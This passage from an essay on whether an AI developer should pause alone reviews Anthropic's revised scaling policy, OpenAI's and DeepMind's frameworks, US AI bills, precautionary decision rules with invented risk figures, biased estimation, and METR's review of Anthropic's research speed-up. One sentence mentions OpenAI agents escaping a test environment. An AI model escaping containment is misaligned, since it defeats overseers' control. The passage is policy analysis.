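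According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. If Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model, it satisfies half of the condition in the table's first row. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. That evidence is hard to get if, as Amodei believes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

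Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, as its policy has said explicitly since April. The company says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even where no scenario requires it. Amodei adds that it would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Critics who wanted it to act on either statement would have to persuade its leaders.

Besides the fear of falling behind, Anthropic gave a reason for the change that resembles Kaplow's point about incentives. Crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one, and this could have given the public a false picture of the risk.

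GovAI's analysts were at first rather negative about the change. They think that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and could have prompted action on the problem that Anthropic says it cannot solve alone. They do not expect the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies deployment. They also worry that competitors will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They argue that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should do more to promote regulation. Amodei's proposals for legislation in November partly answer that criticism.

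On balance, though, they came to prefer the new policy. They thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old one, and that invoking the exception would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. If they are right, the old burden looked stricter than it was. But the old policy gave outsiders a public promise to hold Anthropic to, and the company would have had to explain publicly why it was not keeping that promise.

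### What Anthropic must disclose about marginal risk

A company that continues despite high risk can still argue that its own systems add little to the danger, given the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. Anthropic calls this *marginal risk analysis*. If it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it has to cover these points in its risk report:

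- how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison influenced its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or developing more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose directors. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve. Anthropic must disclose the comparison if marginal risk plays any part, so it could give marginal risk a smaller role and disclose the comparison without needing the extra approval.

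Outside review is more limited. Anthropic must commission it when a report on a highly capable model leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also request it. The reviewer publishes an opinion but cannot stop the company from going ahead.

A marginal risk argument is weaker than a backfire claim. In the first invented example, A's work has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' work has an 8% chance. If these dangers are independent, A's work raises the total risk from 8% to 9.84%, an increase of 1.84 points, which is almost the full 2. A's contribution looks small only if the rivals' risk is very high. If their risk were 80%, A would add 0.4 points. The argument works better for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who can get the same help from B's model loses little when A withholds its own, but losing control of A's system would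 be an additional danger whatever B sells.

Anthropic's list of requirements does not specifically include an estimate of how rivals would respond to a pause, so the company could meet all of them without supporting the claim that led it to drop its promise, which was that a lone pause would backfire.

Anthropic also does not define a "strong argument" as a probability. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based its case about misaligned models on eight claims, for example that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Such wording is hard to compare with a threshold like two-thirds. The claims also concern the company's own systems, and even if they were all true, they would not show whether a pause helps.

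### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's provisions

OpenAI's rule on rivals is closer to Anthropic's old exception. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires strong safeguards by default for models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may relax them if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, so the safeguards stay in place if it does not know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

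The condition about overall risk is close to the question A's board must answer, because it covers the world's risk and not just OpenAI's share. But OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and the provision is about weakening safeguards, so it does not set out when the company should stop training because of what rivals are doing.

Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its decision to adopt them may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. It does not specify how much evidence about rivals it would need, or what it would do if it had none, so an outsider could not easily tell whether it had broken the rule.

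### The burden under three bills in Congress

Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should have to make a strong argument for safety, and that outside bodies should decide whether the argument is good enough. Three bills before Congress would create outside checks for all American developers, although the burden would differ. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each bill would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

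Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer would bear the burden of persuasion, because the model would stay unreleased if the regulator remained unconvinced. Under the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. One of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

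The SAFE AI Act would also change who has the evidence. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use, so they would depend less on what a company chose to show them. MONITOR and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations instead. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A developer that wrongly judged its model safe would have to pay for some of the harm, even if nobody could prove the danger in advance.

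The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, the government would bear the burden of proof in an emergency. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

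A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding, so the company could resume by default. Under MONITOR, by contrast, a developer would have to wait as long as the regulator remained in doubt.

The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. They also think it is the first bill to address pace directly, since the regulator could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or how much they put into developing frontier models. Limits on every American developer would reduce the danger of one American company replacing another, but would not bind developers abroad.

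An emergency order against one company would force it to pause alone, since its rivals could carry on. Under the July text of FRONTIER, the government would have to prove that the company's model was dangerous, which is not the same as proving that stopping it would lower total risk.

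## Applying precaution when both courses carry catastrophic risk

If A's board is still in doubt about the pause, someone will probably suggest erring on the side of caution, an idea known in environmental and health policy as the *precautionary principle*. The principle is easy to apply when one course is clearly the cautious one. It is harder to apply here because A could cause a catastrophe either by continuing or by pausing and letting a more dangerous rival take the lead.

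### Three claims about precaution

People use the term "precautionary principle" for at least three claims. The mildest is that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. By this standard, A's board could not refuse to pause merely because nobody had proved its next system dangerous. It would also have to consider the replacement effect, even without proof that rivals would fill the gap.

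Anthropic's policy seems to use uncertainty as an excuse, because it requires delay only when there is clear or strong evidence about rivals. But the Rio text covers only cost-effective measures, and Anthropic could reply that a pause is not cost-effective if it may raise total risk. Some versions of the precautionary principle have no such limit. For example, the risk researcher Terje Aven's version, which *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* criticizes, requires people either to take precautions or to give up the activity.

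A stronger claim is that whoever proposes a risky activity must prove it safe. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed that the burden of proof should fall on an activity's proponent, not the public. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, critics often take this to require absolute certainty, when it requires proponents to meet some lower threshold. The Wingspread statement also calls for examining every alternative, including doing nothing. A would therefore have to consider both how safe its own system is and how B and C would respond to a pause.

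The strongest claim is that the worst case should govern the decision. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, quotes the declaration of a 1994 conference on Europe's seas, which says that even a small doubt about an activity's safety is enough to stop it if the worst case is sufficiently serious.

### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls strong versions of the principle "literally paralyzing". He thinks they give no guidance because every option, including inaction, creates some risk. For example, strict testing of a new drug protects patients from side effects, but some people may die waiting for a drug that works.

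The rule from the 1994 declaration would paralyse A's board in this way. In the example where one system is decisive, total risk is 0.140 if A continues, and either 0.144 or 0.132 if it pauses. The rule forbids A from continuing, because its system might cause a catastrophe, and from pausing, because a rival might then cause one. Pausing for a month or working at half speed would break the rule for the same reasons.

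Sunstein argues that people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect the side effects of a precaution. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July, a director could easily have pictured A's own system doing the same. Another director, who had just read about Chinese open-weight models, might picture a careless rival instead, and each would think precaution supported their side.

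Defenders of the principle reply that most versions apply only to severe harm, and that the harms of regulating and of not regulating are rarely balanced. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no restrictions, and that those they did impose were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This reply works well for sweeteners but poorly for a lone pause, where both sides fear the same catastrophe and the invented risk figures differ by less than one percentage point.

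Ignoring dangers for which there is little evidence doesn't resolve the contradiction. Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that it returns whenever the harm from the precaution also passes the evidence threshold.

John Weckert and Jim Moor try to resolve the conflict by ranking the duty not to harm people above the duty to do them good. Clarke replies that the first duty is not always stronger. If a well-meaning bystander is about to set off a bomb, it seems right to knock the bystander out with a rock to save everyone else. Steel adds that a government acts when it regulates, so any harm it causes breaches the stronger duty. Steel's objection has less force against a company that only stops its own work, so the ranking may give A's board a moral reason to pause. That reason is weaker if B built its systems by copying A's research, because people also have a duty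 to avert harm that their past conduct may cause.

### Gardiner's conditions for relying on the worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. It avoids paralysis because it compares the options, but in many situations it is absurdly cautious. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago. Reaching Chicago in time means flying, and the plane might crash, so someone following maximin would take the dull job.

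The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions. The first three come from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees, and the options that the rule rejects must have possible outcomes that are unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) argues that climate change meets Rawls's three conditions.

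| Condition | Climate change, according to Gardiner | A's lone pause |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Met for abrupt changes in climate | Probably met, since nobody knows how rivals would respond |
| Little interest in gains above the guaranteed minimum | Arguably met, since stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production | Not met, since the possible gain is a lower risk of catastrophe |
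| Unacceptable outcomes under the rejected options | Met, since some predicted outcomes are catastrophic | Met, but the option that the rule selects may also end in catastrophe |

For A, maximin selects continuing, because its total risk of 0.140 is lower than the 0.144 that a pause might produce. The board would then give up the chance of reducing total risk to 0.132. Gardiner's condition about gains is meant for cases where caution requires giving up something people can do without, like a little economic growth, but here the board would be giving up safety. Continuing also does not guarantee an acceptable minimum, since it leaves a 14% risk of catastrophe.

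Maximin favors continuing only if the board treats a level of risk as an outcome. If the only possible outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", both courses have the same worst case, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

The condition that outcomes be realistic is less of a problem here. Hopster observes that writers on the precautionary principle seem to agree that it applies only to realistic threats, not far-fetched ones. Clarke notes that Gardiner has not found a principled way to tell the two apart. But both possible responses by rivals seem realistic, so a stricter test would probably not exclude either.

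Critics also think that the conditions make maximin of little use. Clarke points out that opponents of genetically modified crops care deeply about feeding the world but doubt that the crops would achieve it. The condition about gains would therefore exclude one of the debates in which people most often invoke precaution. Steel objects that when all the conditions hold, the decision is so easy that rival rules lead to the same choice as maximin.

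A pause that every developer joined and could verify would fit the conditions better, because no rival would continue development and the main downside would be delayed benefits. Even then, people who expect AI to cure diseases would not agree that they care little about those benefits.

### Steel's tests of consistency and efficiency

Steel keeps the precautionary principle but requires precautions to be proportional, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also recommend against it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions. To construct a rule, the decision-maker sets a safety target, counts missing it as the harm, and then looks for the weakest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

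Suppose A's board wants to keep total risk at or below 0.135. It first applies a weak standard, rejecting any course that might miss the target. This rules out both continuing, which would put the risk at 0.140, and pausing, which might put it at 0.144. The board then raises the standard and rejects only a course that would miss the target however rivals respond. Continuing still fails, but pausing passes because it might reduce the risk to 0.132, so A should pause.

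A different target can reverse the answer. If the target is 0.142, continuing meets it in every case and pausing might not, so even the weak standard gives consistent advice to continue. If the target is 0.050, both courses miss it whatever rivals do, and raising the standard never makes the advice consistent. The board would then need another precaution, such as an agreement that also binds B and C.

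Steel's method therefore removes the paralysis in some cases, but the board still has to choose the target. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Steel's book leaves terms like "catastrophic" undefined. Steel argues that a carbon tax would not be an economic catastrophe, because it would cost only 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. The reviewer accepts that this case is clear but asks how to judge unclear ones.

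Efficiency matters once several precautions have passed the consistency test. If a 14-day wait and a one-year pause both passed, the wait would be the better choice under Steel's rule, assuming it burdened A less.

### Why two cautious rules disagree about the pause

A board without probabilities could also use *minimax regret*. The regret of a course is the risk it leads to minus the lowest risk A could have achieved if it had known how rivals would respond. The rule selects the course whose largest regret is smallest.

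| Invented figures | Total risk if rivals fill the gap | Total risk if rivals slow | Highest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A continues | 0.140 (regret 0) | 0.140 (regret 0.008) | 0.140 | 0.008 |
| A pauses | 0.144 (regret 0.004) | 0.132 (regret 0) | 0.144 | 0.004 |

Maximin favours continuing and minimax regret favours pausing. They disagree because maximin uses only the highest risk in each row. If rivals slowed so much that a pause reduced total risk to 0.050, maximin would still favour continuing, because a pause could still lead to 0.144. Minimax regret also counts the reduction in risk that A would miss by continuing, which in that case would be 0.090.

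Sven Ove Hansson describes a similar conflict over a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, prove unnecessary or fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the lake's death is a harm of 12 and the harm to animals is 5. If the treatment fails, the total harm is 17, while doing nothing leads to at most 12, so doing nothing is the better choice under maximin. Treatment is the better choice under minimax regret, because it is at most 5 worse than the best option, while doing nothing could be 7 worse. In both examples, the remedy does worse under maximin because, if it fails, it adds its own harm to the original problem.

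Hansson regards maximin as the truly precautionary rule, because precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that a cautious choice would give up.

Both rules can lead to a bad choice when the board has some idea of the probabilities. If a pause is only 1% likely to backfire, maximin still favours continuing, although a pause would reduce expected risk from 0.140 to about 0.132. If the pause is 90% likely to backfire, minimax regret still favours pausing, although that would raise expected risk to about 0.143. With two courses and two possible responses, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming even odds.

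Adding an option that the board will not choose can also change which option minimax regret favours. Suppose A could speed up, which would lower total risk to 0.130 if rivals fill gaps, but raise it to 0.150 if they tend to follow A's pace. The largest regrets are then 0.010 for continuing, 0.014 for pausing and 0.018 for speeding up, so the rule now favours continuing. This breaks a common requirement of rational choice, that an acceptable option should remain acceptable when others are removed. A director could therefore get the answer they wanted by adding the right option to the agenda.

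### A regret argument against pausing

A 2026 forum essay, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, uses minimax regret to argue against a pause that countries might agree to but secretly break. A country that keeps the agreement risks an adversary building superintelligence and gaining permanent control, while one that cheats risks being caught and facing sanctions or a military strike. The essay gives superintelligence an enormous but finite value for whoever gets it first, so the largest regret from pausing is far greater than the largest regret from cheating.

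The essay reaches the opposite result from the table because it counts one country's gains and losses and assumes that winning is good for the winner. The table counts only the chance of a catastrophe for the world. A commenter objected that the AI might be the only winner, leaving every country extinct or powerless, and that a pause gives time to reduce this risk. In the running example, that time reduces the risk from A's own system from 0.10 to 0.06. The author conceded that V would then be a lottery rather than a clear reward, but said a pause would still be impossible to verify.

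Even a small prize for being first can reverse the result in the table. Let z be the value to A of building the decisive system itself, expressed as the reduction in total risk that A would consider equally good. A pause lowers A's chance of building that system from 0.60 to 0.40, which costs A 0.2z however rivals respond. The largest regrets become

0.004 + 0.2z for pausing and 0.008 − 0.2z for continuing.

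These are equal when z = 0.01. If A values being first more than a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of global catastrophe, minimax regret favors continuing. A's shareholders might accept that valuation, but the rest of the world has little reason to, and the benefit to A of being first is irrelevant to a claim about total risk.

The author, however, expects the countries that break a pause to be the most reckless. If so, the system that replaced A's would be more dangerous than average, and A's pause would be more likely to backfire.

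### Peterson's charge of incoherence

Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle contradicts itself. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that it also contradicts other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out Peterson's argument and disputes it. Peterson starts from a modest version of the principle: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, we should choose the other, provided that the two catastrophes are equally bad and neither has a negligible probability.

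Peterson then adds three conditions. Preferences must rank all the options consistently. An option that does at least as well as another in every circumstance must not rank below it. The third, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition, is that a lower chance of catastrophe must be able to compensate exactly for worse prospects in other respects. Peterson proves that nobody can satisfy these conditions and the precautionary principle at once.

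Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, gives a simpler version of the conflict. Two options have the same possible outcomes. Exactly one outcome is catastrophic, and none is negligibly unlikely. If the first option is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, precaution makes it unacceptable. But anyone who allows trade-offs will contradict this by accepting the riskier option in at least one such case, perhaps because it makes a cure for cancer much more likely.

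Boyer-Kassem has three replies to Peterson. The proof assumes that decision-makers can list every possible outcome, whereas precaution matters most when they may be surprised, as they were by the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. The Archimedean condition assumes that ordinary benefits can compensate for a greater chance of catastrophe, which believers in precaution deny. And under Peterson's version of the principle, only the most likely fatal outcome of each option counts.

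The third reply uses the example of a leaking nuclear plant that can be repaired in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method kills the repair team in one scenario, which has a 20% chance, and the other kills them in five scenarios, each with a 10% chance. Under Peterson's version, we would compare 20% with 10% and choose the second method, although its total risk is 50%. A lone pause raises the same issue, because A, B and C could each cause a catastrophe and the board needs to consider all three.

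Peterson rejected these replies in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem defended them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Stewart's result strengthens Peterson's side because it needs only one case in which a trade-off is acceptable, and does not require people to compare every pair of outcomes in value or every pair of events in likelihood. A believer in precaution can still avoid this result by refusing every such trade-off, but that position is very demanding.

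For A's board, Peterson's argument is less of a problem than Sunstein's. If the board cares only about total risk, it can consistently choose whichever course is less likely to end in catastrophe, but it does not know which course that is. Peterson's conflict arises when the board also considers other goods, such as faster medical research, and has to decide whether any amount of them could justify a higher risk.

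### What precaution can still do

Stewart suggests considering trade-offs before applying precaution. The board would start with every probability of backfire it considers reasonable and keep each course that has the lowest expected risk under at least one of them. It would then apply a cautious rule to the courses that remain. If the reasonable range were 30% to 60%, only pausing would remain, since continuing is better only when the probability of backfire is above two-thirds. If the range were 30% to 80%, both courses would remain, and the board would have to choose between maximin, which favours continuing, and minimax regret, which favours pausing.

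Precaution can also justify demanding more evidence as the stakes rise. Toxicologists often take a dose that seems safe in animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people, because animal experiments may not predict effects in people. A test that misses one dangerous model in a hundred might be good enough if the worst result is an annoyed customer, but not if the model could kill millions. The same caution should apply to the managers' prediction that rivals would fill the gap, because an error there could also contribute to a catastrophe.

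Higher stakes do not necessarily favour either course. If the possible harm and benefit of a pause both doubled, the two-thirds threshold would stay the same, but finding out how rivals would respond would become twice as valuable. At even odds, knowing their response in advance would reduce expected risk from 0.138 to 0.136 under the present figures, and from 0.136 to 0.132 if both effects were twice as large. Precaution also favours steps that A can reverse if the evidence changes.

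Finally, the board can reject any option that is worse than another however the uncertainty turns out. In Gan's model of two countries, for example, a 12-month pause devoted to safety research is less risky than one that gives the computing power to customers, or than racing at full speed. This holds whether the danger ends when the first country arrives or only when both have, so a leader that believed the model could reject the other two courses without knowing which is true.

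A's board cannot settle its main question this way, because continuing is better than pausing if rivals fill the gap and worse if they slow down too. But the board can rule out badly designed pauses, including any that would leave A's safety researchers idle when they could work without adding risk.

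## Weighing estimates from people with a stake in the answer

To apply the two-thirds standard, A's board needs to estimate the probability that a pause would backfire. A's own managers know the most about its lead and its safety work, but their income may depend on the answer, and most outsiders with an opinion also have something to gain. If the board ignored all of them, it would have little evidence left, so it has to decide how much to discount each person's estimate.

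### Experiments on self-serving judgement

People can honestly reach the conclusion that suits them. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had pairs of business students act out a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both students read the same 27 pages of background and testimony, and each knew the other had too. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, the plaintiff would get $30,560, the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same file. The students did not know this amount.

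Before negotiating, each student guessed the award. Accurate guesses earned a reward, and the money each student won or saved in the negotiation counted towards a course grade. Even so, plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 more than defendants on average, and 9 of the 26 pairs failed to settle. Another 23 pairs read a short warning that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs. In those pairs the gap was about $4,700, only one pair failed to settle, and average legal costs were about half as high.

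An earlier experiment with the same lawsuit varied when the students learned which side they were on. Those who found out only after reading the file showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily. This suggests that people become biased as they take in the evidence, by giving more weight to whatever helps their side. Telling students about the bias, without asking them to list anything, did not help. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were not.

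In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the comparison between participants who learned their role early and those who learned it late, this time in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role from the start again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival models predict the data, favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, because the results went in the same direction and the way participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect. The bias is probably real, but the first experiments may have exaggerated it.

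The finding that listing weaknesses helps comes from 49 pairs, and the replication did not test it. The standard error of the $4,700 gap implies a 95% range from about −$8,000 to $17,000, so listing weaknesses may have removed the bias entirely or left much of it in place.

Babcock and colleagues cite research suggesting that experienced negotiators and trial lawyers have the same bias as these students, and *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found it among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. But bias could be harder to detect in a board deciding on a pause, for two reasons. First, the students were guessing a number that already existed, whereas A's directors may never learn whether the pause they rejected would have backfired. Second, the experiments measured bias as a gap between opposing sides, but A's directors are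 all on the same side, so they could share a bias without any gap between their estimates.

The board can still use both remedies. Before the managers present their claim that a pause would backfire, the board can ask them to list its weaknesses, and it can ask pause advocates to do the same for their claim that a pause would help. People at A know which company they work for, but outside reviewers could read a file with the companies' names removed and judge whether a pause by the leading company would backfire before they learned who had hired them.

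### Who gains from which claim

| Party | Claim that suits it | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| A developer deciding whether to pause | Our own pause would backfire | Revenue, staff and its place in the race |
| The market leader | Everyone should slow down together | Rules that keep rivals behind it |
| A rival close behind | The leader's pause would help | A chance to overtake |
| A group campaigning for a pause | A pause would help | Donations, members and influence |
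| An outside evaluator | Developers need closer outside scrutiny | Funding and access |

The developers have by far the most money at stake. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were heading towards share listings that could break records, although OpenAI had postponed its listing until at least 2027 while it continued its safety work. A long lone pause just before a listing could cost a company's owners a lot of money. Campaigners have less money at stake, but someone who has argued for a pause for years would be embarrassed to admit that it would backfire.

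These interests can conflict. A market leader would benefit from a speed limit that stopped rivals from catching up, but lose from one that stopped it from extending its lead. A global catastrophe would also harm A's managers, so they have a strong reason to get the answer right as well as a reason to prefer a particular answer.

Statements deserve more attention when the speaker gives something up to make them. ABC News mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned with a dire warning about the technology. Giving up the job is good evidence that the researcher meant it, though a sincere person can still be wrong about the danger or about what a pause would do.

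### How much to discount a source

A source's claim is informative only if the source would have been less likely to make it had it been false. If p is the board's probability of backfire before it hears from the source, and p′ is its probability afterwards, then

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × (t / f),

where t is how often the source predicts backfire when a pause really would backfire, and f is how often it does so when the pause would not. Suppose the board starts at even odds and hears from one of these people:

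| Invented figures | Predicts backfire when true | Predicts backfire when false | Board's probability if the source predicts backfire | Board's probability if the source predicts help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's finance chief | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| An outside analyst | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| A commentator who nearly always predicts backfire | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Only the analyst's warning raises the board's estimate that a pause would backfire above two-thirds, the level needed to justify continuing. If the board starts from even odds, a source that warns 90% of the time when a pause would backfire can justify continuing only if it gives false alarms less than 45% of the time when a pause would not backfire.

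The finance chief's warning barely changes the board's estimate. If the finance chief instead said that a pause would help, the board's probability of backfire would fall from 50% to 25%, because finance chiefs seldom say that without good reason.

The calculation also shows that a source's bias does not refute its claim. The commentator's warning leaves the board at 50%, where it started. A warning would be evidence that the pause would help only if its source predicted backfire more often when that prediction was false than when it was true, and a financial stake does not make someone do that. A critic who shows that A's managers profit from a backfire claim has given the board a reason to look for better evidence, but no reason to think that the pause would help.

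Several weak sources can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Three people with the finance chief's rates who reached the same conclusion separately would raise the probability to 68%, just over the threshold. But if they had all read the same internal forecast, the board should treat them as little more than one source and stay near 56%. The same applies to three campaign groups that cite the same article.

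The board will have to estimate the error rates roughly, since nobody will supply them. It could compare what the managers predicted about earlier delays at A with what happened. It could also ask whether they would expect a pause by B to backfire if B were the leader. Above all, it should separate the managers' opinion from anything it can check. If the managers produce dated test results showing that B is three months behind, the board can have someone verify the results, and then it matters much less who supplied them.

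### The unilateralist's curse

Honest mistakes can cause trouble even when nobody has a stake. Suppose several parties could each take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it only if it believes the step would do good. The step happens if even one party believes this, and that party is likely to be the one with the most optimistic estimate. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper of that name.

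The risk grows quickly with the number of parties. Let the true value of the step be −1, so that it would do harm, and let each party's estimate equal the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One party then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. With n independent parties, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − 0.84ⁿ,

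which is about 40% for three parties and 58% for five. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each party give weight to what the others think, for example by sharing evidence, holding a vote or demanding a higher estimate before acting alone. A careful bidder at an auction reasons similarly and bids below their own valuation, because winning is a sign of having overestimated what the item is worth.

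One developer can build a dangerous system or pause without the others' consent, but the curse is a stronger argument against building. One developer may be able to cause a global catastrophe that the others could not undo. A mistaken pause usually does less damage. In the invented figures, a mistaken one-year pause adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, and A can start again if it sees rivals filling the gap. The difference is smaller if A would permanently lose a decisive lead by pausing.

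However, an argument against building is not necessarily an argument for A to stop while B and C continue. If B and C will build anyway, the curse still applies when A stops. Stopping could even make matters worse, because the developers most worried about the danger are likely to drop out first, which would leave the most optimistic ones in charge of the technology.

A's board might also wonder whether it is more optimistic about pausing than other developers are. Suppose it reads the evidence as favouring a pause, but four other developers have considered the same question and think A's pause would backfire. If all five were independent and each was right 70% of the time, the probability that the pause would help would be only about 7%. If the other four would have given the same answer whatever the evidence, the probability would stay at 70%. The right figure is probably between the two.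 Each of the four may have thought mainly about its own pause, and each has commercial reasons to continue. The people who run AI companies are also a selected group, because those who thought the work too dangerous mostly never joined or have left. Their agreement that building is worthwhile is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

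A board could ask outsiders to check what its managers claim. Anthropic did something like this in the autumn of 2026, when it let the evaluator METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

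METR saw much information that the public could not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this information, which includes data on several stages of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

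Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considers that figure very uncertain.

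Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. A board that heard only from enthusiastic staff could easily confuse the two.

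METR and Anthropic disagreed about how to describe the results. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

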